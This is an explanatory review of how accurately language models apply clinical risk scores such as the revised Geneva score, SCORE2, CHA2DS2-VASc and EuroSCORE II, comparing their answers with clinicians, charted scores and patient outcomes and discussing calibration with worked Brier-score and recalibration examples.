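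Full notes make the test harder. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) changed single vital signs in the notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients. On average, eight models moved their estimated risk of death in the expected direction for 67 percent of changes in the full notes, compared with 88 percent in short templates that contained only the variables under study. A model that passes on bare profiles may give a vital sign too little weight when it appears in a long note.

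Some of the directions counted as wrong may be reasonable. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues took the expected direction from general severity bands, under which a systolic blood pressure of 130 is worse than one of 95. Many intensive-care doctors would worry more about the patient at 95. A score validated on similar patients would be a better guide to which way the estimate should move.

### Repeating, rewording and adding details

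The builder needs to know how much the model's answers vary on an identical prompt before interpreting a change in them. In the Geneva study, Claude put 23 to 27 percent of patients in a different category when the same prompt was run a second time. The two runs still agreed with each other more often than with the score, by 30 to 34 percentage points when the prompt listed absent findings, so most of Claude's disagreement with the score was consistent rather than random.

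Average scores can hide this kind of variation. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 had a middling average but was by far the least repeatable model tested. Its rating for one case moved by 11 points on a 15-point scale across three rounds.

Asking a model the same question several times can also help identify answers that need checking. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to stage gum disease in three sessions. When Claude's answers split two to one, the majority answer was wrong in 7 of 12 cases, compared with 7 of 92 when all three agreed. Having a dentist check only the split cases would still have missed the seven errors on which all three answers agreed.

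A reworded case must keep the same facts, so the shorter Geneva prompt needed its line about unlisted findings. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) found that treating missing findings as normal put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a risk category.

Changes in tone are harder to control because a new phrase can suggest a different illness. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote cases in more emotional or hesitant language, or changed the patient's gender. They asked five models and a group of physicians whether the patient needed a visit, a test or only care at home. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer in 91.7 percent of decisions on the original cases, but its agreement fell by 10 points when the language became more colorful.

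To check that the rewording hadn't changed the clinical content, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 or more. The physicians changed by less than a point, but that comparison is partly circular because the cases were selected for stable physician answers. The models' losses are still reason for caution about those systems, all of which are now old.

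In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) tested whether irrelevant details change models' risk ratings. They gave four models 50 invented patients and asked for each patient's risk of psychiatric hospitalization. They then added up to 50 facts, such as eye color or a liking for chocolate, five at a time, and repeated every query five times. GPT-4o mini's ratings drifted further from the original as facts were added, under all four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings showed no reliable drift under most of the prompts.

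A detail that a score leaves out can still matter medically. The revised Geneva score gives no points for estrogen treatment, but *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* lists two other clot rules that count it. A builder should therefore test estrogen separately from an irrelevant detail such as eye color. A model is wrong to change its estimate because of eye color, but it may be right to change it because of estrogen.

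### What disagreement can mean

When a model's rating differs from the score, four explanations are worth separating.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model means something else by "low" or "high" | Ask for a probability, or state the cut-offs | Patients with the same score get similar probabilities |
| It uses another valid score | Name the revised Geneva score in the prompt | Agreement rises sharply |
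| It uses knowledge the score leaves out | Add one such fact and keep the score fixed | The estimate moves as other evidence predicts |
| It weighs or adds the findings badly | Name the score, then repeat and reword the case | Errors remain, and answers to the same patient vary |

The first explanation is plausible for some of Claude's errors. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models don't have a stable way of matching probabilities to words. Claude may also have been judging risk for a different group of patients. MDCalc notes that about 30 percent of patients in the score's early studies had an embolism, compared with roughly 10 percent in some later emergency departments. If the findings shift the odds equally in both settings, the intermediate group's risk falls from 28 to about 9 percent, which could defensibly be called low. The high group's risk falls from 74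 to about 42 percent, which is still not low.

Different cut-offs can't explain the whole pattern either. If Claude had added up the published points and only used different cut-offs, it would always have put patients with equal totals in the same category. In the first run with absent findings listed, it put the two patients in different categories in 57 percent of the equal-score pairs that Heston and Hwang compared. That is about twice as often as a single patient's category changed when the case was repeated.

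Some disagreements could arise because Claude used a different score. On the Wells criteria, the 72-year-old gets 1.5 points for heart rate and 1.5 for surgery, and an earlier clot adds another 1.5. The total is 3 without the clot and 4.5 with it, which are low and moderate risk, whereas the revised Geneva score gives intermediate and high. If the doctor also considers an embolism the most likely diagnosis, Wells adds 3 points to each total, which makes them moderate and high. Claude named Wells instead of a Geneva score in only 36 of the 392 replies that showed reasoning, so this probably explains few of its errors.

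A model may not follow the rule it states, so it is better to estimate the weight it gives each finding from its answers. Psychologists do the same with human judges and call it policy capturing. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that the weights people state only partly match those estimated from their judgments, and that a poor match can come from inconsistent judgment as well as from a lack of self-knowledge. The 384 patients suit this method because each yes-or-no finding is present in exactly half of them, so its weight can be estimated as the difference in average rating between patients with and without it. Wells gives no points for age or for a heart rate of 88, so a model that followed it would show almost no effect for either, whatever weights it stated.

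Knowledge about the individual patient can't explain Claude's disagreement, because the prompts contained only the score's own inputs. With a real note, such knowledge could explain a disagreement, and MDCalc tells doctors that their overall clinical impression takes precedence over the rule. To test for it, the builder could add estrogen treatment to the note of the 72-year-old with 8 points and see whether the estimated probability rises on repeated runs. Checking whether the higher estimate is also more accurate would require data on how often such patients turn out to have a clot.

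For Claude Opus 4.8, the best-supported explanation is that it misapplies the rule, since its totals were wrong and the wording affected its answers. A control run is still needed that names the revised Geneva score and asks for the same 384 classifications. If agreement rose to nearly 100 percent, the problem would mainly be how Claude approaches an open question. If agreement stayed near 42 percent with absent findings listed, Claude would be unreliable at applying the score even when asked for it by name.

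## Comparing models with clinicians, on written cases and hospital records

To judge how worrying it would be if a model got one risk score in five wrong, it helps to know how often clinicians get the score wrong for the same patients. In most hospitals, a busy clinician would otherwise calculate the score, and may also misread a note, misremember a rule or skip the score altogether.

### How often clinicians get scores wrong

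Clinicians can get different answers from the same calculator and the same patient file. In *An interrater reliability analysis of preoperative mortality risk calculators* (Vernooij, Roovers and colleagues, 2024), five anesthesiologists read the files of 34 high-risk patients being considered for surgery and estimated each patient's risk of death with three online calculators. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from differences between patients, was 0.46 for one calculator and 0.63 and 0.65 for the others. The anesthesiologists disagreed most on matters of judgment, such as how urgent the operation was, but they sometimes also entered different sexes for the same patient. None of them used these calculators regularly, so practiced users might agree more.

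Other studies recalculate the scores that doctors recorded. *Real-world risk assessment and treatment initiation among patients with myelofibrosis* (Verstovsek, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the charts of 491 Americans with a bone marrow cancer whose treatment depends on a risk category. Physicians hadn't recorded a category at diagnosis for 30 percent of them. When the researchers applied each physician's own scoring system to the charted facts, 41 percent of the 343 recorded categories were wrong, and 78 percent of the wrong ones were too low. The paper's more prominent figure of 43 percent comes from checking every category against a single scoring system, although a third of the physicians' categories came from a different one. Physicians who used a scoring system were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who relied on judgment. Some of the researchers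 worked for Incyte, which sells a drug for the disease and stood to gain from evidence that doctors underestimate risk.

Error rates are lower where trained staff fill in a standard form. Cahill, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating longitudinal data accuracy in postpartum venous thromboembolism risk assessments*, checked 47,489 clot-risk forms from a Dublin maternity hospital against its electronic records. At least one of nine basic facts was wrong on 15 percent of the forms. But in a closer review of 283 forms, the advice about whether a woman needed preventive treatment, or for how long, was wrong on only 6 percent. This is because many scores lead to the same advice.

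Booth, Short and colleagues (2005) warn in *Application of a population-based severity scoring system to individual patients* that the error rate for APACHE II, an intensive-care score, may be impossible to reduce below 15 percent. Random errors mostly cancel out in research on large groups, but not for a single patient.

Human error rates range from 6 percent to more than 40 percent, depending on the score, the setting and what the researchers count as an error, so there is no single human rate to compare a model against.

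### Eleven models and eight clinicians on 30 short cases

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (May 2026) tested models and clinicians on the same patients. SCORE2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. European guidelines convert that percentage into one of three risk categories, using cut-offs that depend on age. They assign a category directly to patients whose other conditions rule out SCORE2.

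Eleven models read the study's 30 invented outpatient notes in Portuguese and English. They had to list the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and choose a category. The prompt didn't include the formula or the cut-offs. Three senior cardiologists who hadn't written the notes set the reference answers. They initially disagreed about the category for three of the 30 patients.

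The models identified the standard risk factors in the notes almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and invented findings) between 0.97 and 0.99. They were much worse at choosing the category. GPT-4o did best, with 67 percent accuracy and a weighted kappa of 0.69, while GPT-5 Nano had 42 percent accuracy and a kappa of 0.40.

Ten of the 11 models underestimated patients' risk category more often than they overestimated it. This is partly because 12 of the 30 patients belonged in the top category, where any error is an underestimate, and only five belonged in the bottom one. But that imbalance doesn't explain why all 11 models' estimated percentages were also too low on average.

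To find where the models went wrong, the researchers entered the values each model had extracted into a spreadsheet with the published SCORE2 formula and cut-offs. They did this for the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Kappa for the model's own category | Kappa after recalculation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
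| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The models had therefore found the right facts, and most of their errors came later. Some came in the final step, where GPT-4o chose a category that contradicted its own percentage in 10 of 40 replies. Others came from deciding whether to use SCORE2, a choice the models didn't face with the spreadsheet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly declined to use SCORE2 in 55 percent of the eligible cases, so better arithmetic alone doesn't explain its improvement. Six of the 11 models ended up at exactly 0.90, which suggests that they all missed the same one or two patients. The cardiologists and the formula may have disagreed on those cases.

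Eight clinicians (three family doctors, three internists and two cardiologists) chose categories for the same 30 patients. Their individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled kappa was 0.52. The paper reports that five models equaled or exceeded the pooled kappa, but its results table shows eight. With only 30 patients, the 95 percent intervals for GPT-4o (0.44 to 0.84) and the pooled clinicians (0.28 to 0.67) overlap a good deal, so the study doesn't establish that even the best model beats the average clinician.

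The spread among the clinicians may matter more than their average. The best clinician did far better than every model, and the worst did worse than all of them. It is unclear from the methods section whether the clinicians could open a SCORE2 calculator. If some did while others estimated the risk without one, that could explain much of the spread. No clinician was wrong by two categories, but six of the models were at least once.

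The recalculated kappas of about 0.9 can't be compared with the clinicians' 0.52, because the recalculation covered only the 20 eligible patients. Nobody recalculated the score from values the clinicians extracted, so the study doesn't show whether the clinicians made their errors at the same step.

### Scores from real hospital letters

Real patient records are longer and messier than written cases. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (July 2026) used routine documents from a heart center in Berlin. For each of 179 patients with atrial fibrillation, the models read a discharge letter. For each of 76 patients with severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), they read two letters and three imaging reports joined together.

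The study covered two point scores, CHA2DS2-VASc for stroke risk and HAS-BLED for the risk of serious bleeding, and one logistic regression equation, EuroSCORE II, for the risk of dying after heart surgery. Two cardiologists independently worked out every component of each score from the documents, without seeing the scores the treating physicians had recorded. A third settled disagreements. The researchers deleted the recorded scores from the text before giving it to the models.

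They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three setups. Krippendorff's alpha in the table measures agreement on risk category and can be read like kappa. The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Source of the score | Alpha | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians' recorded scores | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
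| Model with retrieved publications; code calculates | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline: model with expert instructions; code calculates | 0.78 | 0.89 |

These are averages over the three scores and, for the last three rows, over the six models. The error column mixes points with percentage points, and the 5.81 comes mostly from EuroSCORE II. By that measure, the physicians did much better than models working alone.

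In the pipeline, the model answered a separate question about each component and returned only facts such as laboratory values, dates and drugs. A Python program then applied the scoring criteria to those facts and calculated the score. This prevented errors in both steps. HAS-BLED gives a point for hypertension only if the systolic pressure is above 160, but models working alone often gave it to patients whose blood pressure was under control. They also often miscalculated EuroSCORE II. For five of the six models, the final figure matched the model's own listed components in at most 16 percent of cases. For CHA2DS2-VASc, which needs only addition, the two matched in more than 97 percent of cases for every model.

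Moving the arithmetic into code wasn't enough to match the pipeline. The setup with retrieved publications also used code, but its alpha was half the pipeline's. It lacked the experts' instructions on how to read the letters, such as using the latest HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, to identify diabetes that a letter didn't mention.

The physicians' main failing was leaving scores out. They had recorded HAS-BLED for only 20 percent of the patients with atrial fibrillation, and those scores agreed with the reference no better than chance. For 11 of the 142 patients whose CHA2DS2-VASc score they had recorded, the pipeline running DeepSeek-R1 correctly raised the score to 2 or more, which the study treats as a clear reason to prescribe an anticoagulant. Under the guidelines discussed earlier, the case for an anticoagulant may be weaker for any women among the 11 whose corrected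 score was exactly 2.

In this comparison, the pipeline was more accurate than the scores recorded in the charts, which is easier than outperforming a physician who sits down to calculate the score. Treating physicians may have copied a score from a previous admission, while the cardiologists who set the reference had a form defining every component. The pipeline's instructions may also fit this hospital's way of writing letters better than another's, a risk noted in the study.

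### When the heart team and the formula disagree

Garin, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, used a different reference for EuroSCORE II, the scores from a heart team of cardiologists, surgeons and anesthesiologists at their Swiss hospital. The team had assessed 231 patients with aortic stenosis, whose average score was 4.35 percent. The researchers had a program recalculate the scores by applying the official formula to data extracted from the files, and had language models calculate them directly from the files and the formula. On average, the program's results were 1.88 percentage points below the team's, and the language models' were 1.42 points below.

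Garin and colleagues call this an unexpected advantage for the language model, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. The best of the 12 models had an average absolute error of 5.38 points, which is larger than the error of about 4.35 points that would result from answering zero for every patient.

The program was probably closer to the team for a typical patient. Its average difference has a 95 percent interval of 1.38 to 2.38, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points across the 231 patients. Its root mean squared error would then be √(1.88² + 3.88²), or about 4.3, and its average absolute error can't be larger than that. The paper reports that the model's average absolute error was 1.54 points lower than the program's. Since the model's was 5.38, the program's would be 6.92, which is above the limit. If the subtraction was reversed, the program's would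 be 5.38 − 1.54 = 3.84, which is within it.

A formula defines the EuroSCORE II, so the formula's result is correct whenever the inputs are. Suppose the formula gives 4 percent for a patient and the team recorded 6 percent. A model that answers 5.5 percent is closer to the team's figure but has miscalculated the score.

The team's score could still be based on better information than the program's. Poor mobility is one of the score's inputs, and someone at the meeting may have known that a patient could barely walk when the file didn't mention it. In that case, the formula would have produced the team's score if the program had used the correct input. If the team had recorded its inputs as well as its total, the researchers could have told these cases apart from arithmetic mistakes.

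The clinical team's judgment is the natural reference for a second task, sorting patients into risk groups. Garin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guidelines and a summary of each case, and it agreed with the team on 90 percent of patients. Agreement fell to 82 percent when the summary included EuroSCORE II. The team also considered frailty, anatomy and the patient's wishes, so a model that followed the score too closely would sometimes disagree with the team.

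### What each reference can show

These studies use several kinds of reference, and the same model could have a different error rate against each.

| Reference | What agreement with it shows | What can be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of physicians | The model reads the record as several careful readers do | The panel's conventions, or a mistake its members share |
| Single physician, as for the 50 relabeled MedCalc-Bench cases | The model reads it as one careful reader does | Slips and personal judgment, which nobody can tell apart |
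| Charted score | The model reproduces what the care team recorded | Old or missing scores, and facts that aren't in the documents |
| Recomputed score | The model applies the rule to the stored inputs | Wrong or missing inputs |

A panel is usually the best of these for judging how well a model reads a record, but panels make mistakes too. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on the diagnosis lists of 200 hospital patients. Two orthopedic surgeons and a chiropractor scored each list separately, then agreed on a consensus score. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, matched the consensus exactly for 157 patients (78.5 percent).

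The three raters then reviewed the other 43 cases again. They sided with the model in 11 and with their own consensus in 22. They couldn't decide the remaining 10 because the list was too vague. It might mention kidney failure, for example, without saying how severe it was. Counting the 11 as correct and dropping the 10 gives the model 168 of 190, or 88 percent. The raters knew which answers were their own, so they may have favored them. They didn't recheck the 157 agreements, some of which could be shared mistakes.

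Any two of the raters agreed exactly on 84 to 89 percent of patients. This range is not directly comparable with the model's 78.5 percent, which measures agreement with the raters' consensus rather than with individual raters. A fairer test would compare the consensus with the answers of another clinician who had no part in it, as the SCORE2 study did with its eight clinicians.

### From short cases to long records

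Despite the SCORE2 results, connecting a model to a calculator may not be enough to make it ready for hospital records. In the Berlin results, two setups with the same calculating code performed very differently.

Scores with many items pose a further problem, because small reading errors add up. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, used Alibaba's Qwen3-Next to extract the items of two clot-risk scores from the records of 200 patients in 20 Chinese hospitals. Fixed rules then added up the points. For the Caprini score, the model got 128 of 7,600 items wrong, or 1.7 percent. But the score has 38 items per patient, and about 14 percent of patients ended up in the wrong risk category.

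Many of these errors involved time and context, which are usually explicit in a short vignette. The model recorded 20 patients as confined to bed for more than 72 hours when the reference didn't, and it missed current bed rest in 20 patients for whom the reference recorded it. These two groups may well be mostly the same patients, whom the model moved from a one-point item to a two-point one. In one case, the model inferred long bed rest from notes about raising and dressing a limb after surgery. Another 28 errors were in the three age bands, which Ma and colleagues could have assigned with code.

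Sicker patients are also harder to score. In Borcard and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120B matched the consensus for 98 percent of patients in the healthiest quarter but only 56 percent in the sickest. The human raters also agreed less on the sickest patients, so part of the difficulty comes from the records. Vignettes about fairly healthy outpatients would miss most of this difficulty.

Scanned documents can introduce errors that no vignette would contain. In Garin and colleagues' study, the text-recognition software sometimes turned a checkbox into "x Yes x No". All 12 models treated this as a yes, despite instructions to report missing data. As a result, they recorded high blood pressure in 208 patients, when a manual check found it in 170. EuroSCORE II doesn't use high blood pressure, but CHA2DS2-VASc would have added a point for each patient wrongly recorded as having it.

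A benchmark builder can measure the effect of long records by testing a model on the same patients twice, once using the original documents and once using a physician's short summary of them. The Berlin researchers had earlier found that models made much better treatment decisions when someone had prepared the clinical information by hand. If a model scores well on the summaries and badly on the originals, a better calculator won't help much.

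## Comparing agreement with what happens to patients

A language model that reads the record correctly and applies the calculator perfectly will still give a wrong estimate if the calculator itself is wrong. A calculator's risk estimate is a prediction based on the group of patients its developers fitted it to, and other groups can have events at quite different rates.

### Errors in the calculators themselves

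The Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE), which two American heart organizations published in 2013, estimate the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a successor, PREVENT. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) applied both to the 2013 records of 193,885 members of a Californian health plan and counted events over the next ten years. None of these members had diabetes or known cardiovascular disease, or had recently taken statins, the usual cholesterol-lowering drugs.

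| Predicted ten-year risk | PCE, average prediction | PCE, had an event | PREVENT, average prediction | PREVENT, had an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 7.5 to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 11.6% |

The two calculators ranked patients equally well, with C-statistics of 0.725 and 0.723. But the PCE put about 40,000 people in the top risk band, compared with 9,080 for PREVENT, and predicted twice as many events in that band as occurred. A language model that reproduced the PCE exactly would score perfectly on agreement and make the same twofold error. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two calculators in 298,276 patients and also found that they ranked patients similarly, but that the PCE overestimated risk in every racial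 and ethnic group.

PREVENT's advantage partly depends on whether the aim is to predict risk with or without statin treatment. Almost half of the Californian patients filled a statin prescription during the ten years, which probably prevented some events. Among those who never did, PREVENT underestimated risk. For the patients it placed in the 7.5 to 10 percent band, its average prediction was 8.6 percent, but 13.5 percent had an event. For those the PCE placed in the same band, the average prediction was also 8.6 percent, and 8.3 percent had an event. Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCE comes closer to a patient's risk without a statin, which is what a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to prescribe one.

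I would treat that conclusion with caution, because the study grouped patients by whether they were later prescribed a statin. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year, before any prescription, counts as untreated, while a patient counts as a statin user only if they had no event before their first prescription. This raises the event rate in the untreated group even if statins do nothing. According to *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (2026), American guidelines now use estimates from PREVENT, the newer calculator, to decide who should consider a statin, so an answer key built on the PCE is out of date for that purpose.

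Calculators can also lose calibration when used in another country. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 79,497 people in China for about ten years. It reports that the PCE overestimated men's risk by 34.9 percent, meaning that men had 34.9 percent fewer events than predicted and the predictions were about 54 percent too high. Part of that gap may arise because the study counted only heart attacks and ischemic strokes, while the PCE also covers strokes caused by bleeding. Men had 29 percent more events than PREVENT predicted.

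China-PAR, a calculator developed from Chinese cohorts studied between 1998 and 2001, also mispredicted risk for Chinese women. In one cohort, it predicted almost twice as many events among women as occurred. In another, it had underestimated women's risk by 40 percent.

Li and colleagues then recalibrated the equations. The PCE calculates risk as

risk = 1 − S₀^exp(L − L̄)

Here S₀ is the share of average patients who have no event in ten years, L is the patient's weighted sum of risk factors, and L̄ is the average of that sum. One form of recalibration replaces S₀ and L̄ with local values and keeps the weights. Suppose S₀ rises from 0.95 to 0.967 and L̄ stays the same. An average patient's risk falls from 5 to 3.3 percent, and the risk of a patient with exp(L − L̄) = 2 falls from 9.8 to 6.5 percent. The ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, but a model that gives the published PCE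 result would fail a test that uses the recalibrated version.

SCORE2, the answer key in the study of 30 outpatient notes, has similar problems. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* tested it in UK Biobank alongside PREVENT and the British calculator QRISK3. The three calculators ranked people by risk about equally well but tended to overestimate it, perhaps partly because UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average.

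Kidney equations estimate filtration rate, which a laboratory can measure directly, though at greater cost. When the American task force removed race from CKD-EPI, it accepted that the resulting 2021 equation would typically give estimates about 4 mL/min (per 1.73 square meters of body surface) too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. An estimate of 60 therefore corresponds to a true value of about 64 in a typical Black patient and about 56 in a typical patient who isn't Black, which puts them on opposite sides of the usual cut-off for chronic kidney disease. A test that uses the 2021 equation as its answer key can't detect this error. The choice of kidney equation also affects heart risk estimates, because PREVENT uses kidney function as an input.

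### A worked example with the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability for a patient, and y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not. A lower score is better.

Suppose a calculator gives everyone in a group a 10 percent risk, and 6 percent of them have the event. One model copies the calculator and another answers 6 percent. Their Brier scores are:

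- copying model: 0.06 × 0.90² + 0.94 × 0.10² = 0.0580
- other model: 0.06 × 0.94² + 0.94 × 0.06² = 0.0564

The model that copies the calculator gets a perfect score for agreement. The other model's prediction is better, but it fails because it falls outside the 5 percent tolerance band around the calculator's 10 percent, which runs from 9.5 to 10.5 percent.

The gap of 0.0016 looks tiny for such a large difference in risk. When everyone in a group gets the same prediction p and a share o have the event, the score splits into two parts:

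Brier score = o(1 − o) + (p − o)²

The first part is 0.0564 for both models because neither can tell which patients will have the event. Only the second part depends on the prediction, and for the copying model it is 0.04², or 0.0016. Although small, this corresponds to 40 predicted events that never happen in a group of 1,000 patients.

Small gaps are also easy to miss by chance. The copying model scores better whenever more than 8 percent of the sample have the event. With 100 patients and a true risk of 6 percent, that happens about 15 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level would require about 1,100 patients.

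Gaps between real models can be small too. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.097 for APACHE IVa, an established intensive-care calculator, in 48,184 hospital stays. Giving every patient the average death rate would have scored 0.106. For this reason, many researchers report a scaled version:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score / Brier score of the average rate)

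A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average risk for every patient scores 0. APACHE IVa scores about 0.08. In the invented example, the copying model scores −0.03. The better model scores only 0 because it gives every patient the same risk and so can't rank them. A study therefore needs to report discrimination and calibration separately, in addition to this score.

### Models and scores for bleeding in the gut

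*Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients* (Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with three clinical scores on 384 patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding at two Iranian hospitals. The task was to separate high-risk from low-risk patients before endoscopy, a camera examination of the gut. For each score, the table shows the cut-off that gave the highest average of the two columns.

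| Model or score | High-risk patients identified | Low-risk patients identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 21% | 55% |
| Grok | 70% | 47% | 59% |
| Llama 4 | 35% | 75% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% | 61% | 54% |
| Glasgow-Blatchford, cut-off 7 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| AIMS65, cut-off 1 | 46% | 67% | 56% |
| Rockall, cut-off 2 | 47% | 66% | 56% |

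GPT-5 was the most accurate language model, at 66 percent, but calling every patient low risk would have been right 72 percent of the time. Rajabnia and colleagues conclude that the models were inferior to the clinical scores, especially Glasgow-Blatchford, which had a C-statistic of 0.73. That statistic is calculated across all the score's cut-offs, whereas the models gave only a yes or no. A fairer figure to compare is 68 percent, still clearly higher than any model's.

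However, the scores and the language models seem to have been evaluated against different labels. The results for the scores imply that 230 of 383 patients were high risk, while those for the language models imply 106 of 384, the number given in the text. The results for combinations of a score and a model also appear to use the larger number of high-risk patients, so the reported gain from combining them isn't reliable.

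The conventional machine-learning models did even worse, with at most 54 percent accuracy, but they may have had a different task. A dummy model in the table, which ignores the patient's details, scored 24 percent. If 72 percent of patients are low risk, a dummy that always picks the most common answer should score about 72 percent. A task with more than two possible answers, such as naming the endoscopic finding, would explain the low score.

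A bigger problem for judging risk estimates is that "high risk" described patients' condition on arrival rather than what happened to them later. It meant they had signs such as low blood pressure, a heart rate above 100, fainting or continuing bleeding. The models received many of these facts in the prompt, and the Glasgow-Blatchford score gives points for several of them. The score's lead may therefore come partly from using some of the same signs that defined "high risk". A test against outcomes would count patients who later needed a transfusion or treatment to stop the bleeding, or who died.

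The study did compare the models' answers with one later result, the endoscopy findings. Gemini did best, naming exactly the right findings for 34 percent of patients. The study had no clinical score to compare it with on that task.

### Probabilities from language models on real records

*CURA* (2026), which presents a method for improving the calibration of clinical language models, notes that most earlier studies focused on how well models rank patients. Several 2026 studies also show whether the models' probabilities are realistic.

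In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the emergency-department data and brain scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the probability that each would be disabled or dead at discharge. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant for the probability that each of 435 intensive-care patients with the same condition would die in hospital.

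Two other studies used smaller open models. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B predict death within 90 days from the discharge summaries of cancer patients. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of similar size on several outcomes, including death in hospital. Both calculated the probability from the model's internal scores for each possible answer, instead of asking it to write a number.

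| Model | Had the event | C-statistic | Evidence about its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 0.85 | Too low; scaled Brier score of −0.17 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 20% | 0.87 | Gave 54% of patients a risk of at least 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 0.83 | Predicted death for 69% |
| MedJev | 2.6% | 0.93 | Average prediction of 31.2% |

All four models ranked patients well. GPT-5's C-statistic was slightly higher than the 0.80 of FUNC, an established clinical score, although FUNC was designed to predict recovery at 90 days, not at discharge. But GPT-5's probabilities were so inaccurate that predicting a 79 percent risk for every patient would have produced a better Brier score. With only 175 patients, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5's scaled Brier score runs from −0.58 to 0.10, so the model may be slightly better than the constant prediction.

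Kuo and colleagues didn't analyze calibration, but their published results allow a rough check. GPT-5.3 Instant estimated a risk of death of 50 percent or more for about 237 patients, and only 83 of them (35 percent) died. It overestimated the risk of death, while GPT-5 underestimated the risk of disability, so no simple rule such as halving the model's estimate would correct both.

The prompt can greatly change a model's predicted probabilities. Rewording the question made Qwen3-8B predict death for 36 percent of cancer patients instead of 69 percent. Adding five earlier patients and their outcomes to the reworded prompt lowered this to 18 percent, close to the true rate. The Brier score improved from 0.227 to 0.144, but the C-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.82. The examples mostly made the model predict death less often, and random examples did this just as well as examples from similar patients.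 Giving each patient the average death rate for their cancer still produces a better Brier score, roughly 0.13.

Kuo and colleagues saw the opposite effect when all the examples were patients who had died. The share of patients with a predicted risk of at least 50 percent rose from 54 to about 69 percent.

Recalibration can fix part of this cheaply. MedJev's developers used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to patients with known outcomes:

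new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

If a is 1, the correction shifts every estimate by the same amount in log-odds. A shift that moves a patient from 31.2 to 2.6 percent would move one at 60 percent to about 8 percent. As long as a is positive, the patients stay in the same order of predicted risk. The average gap between MedJev's predicted and observed death rates fell from 28.6 percentage points to about 3 with 50 labeled patients, and to less than 1 in the full recalibration.

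Giving everyone a 2.6 percent risk would also make the gap almost zero, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Fifty patients would typically include only one death, so a hospital should use far more patients. MedJev's excellent ranking may also overstate its performance, since its developers had adapted the model using notes from the same hospital database.

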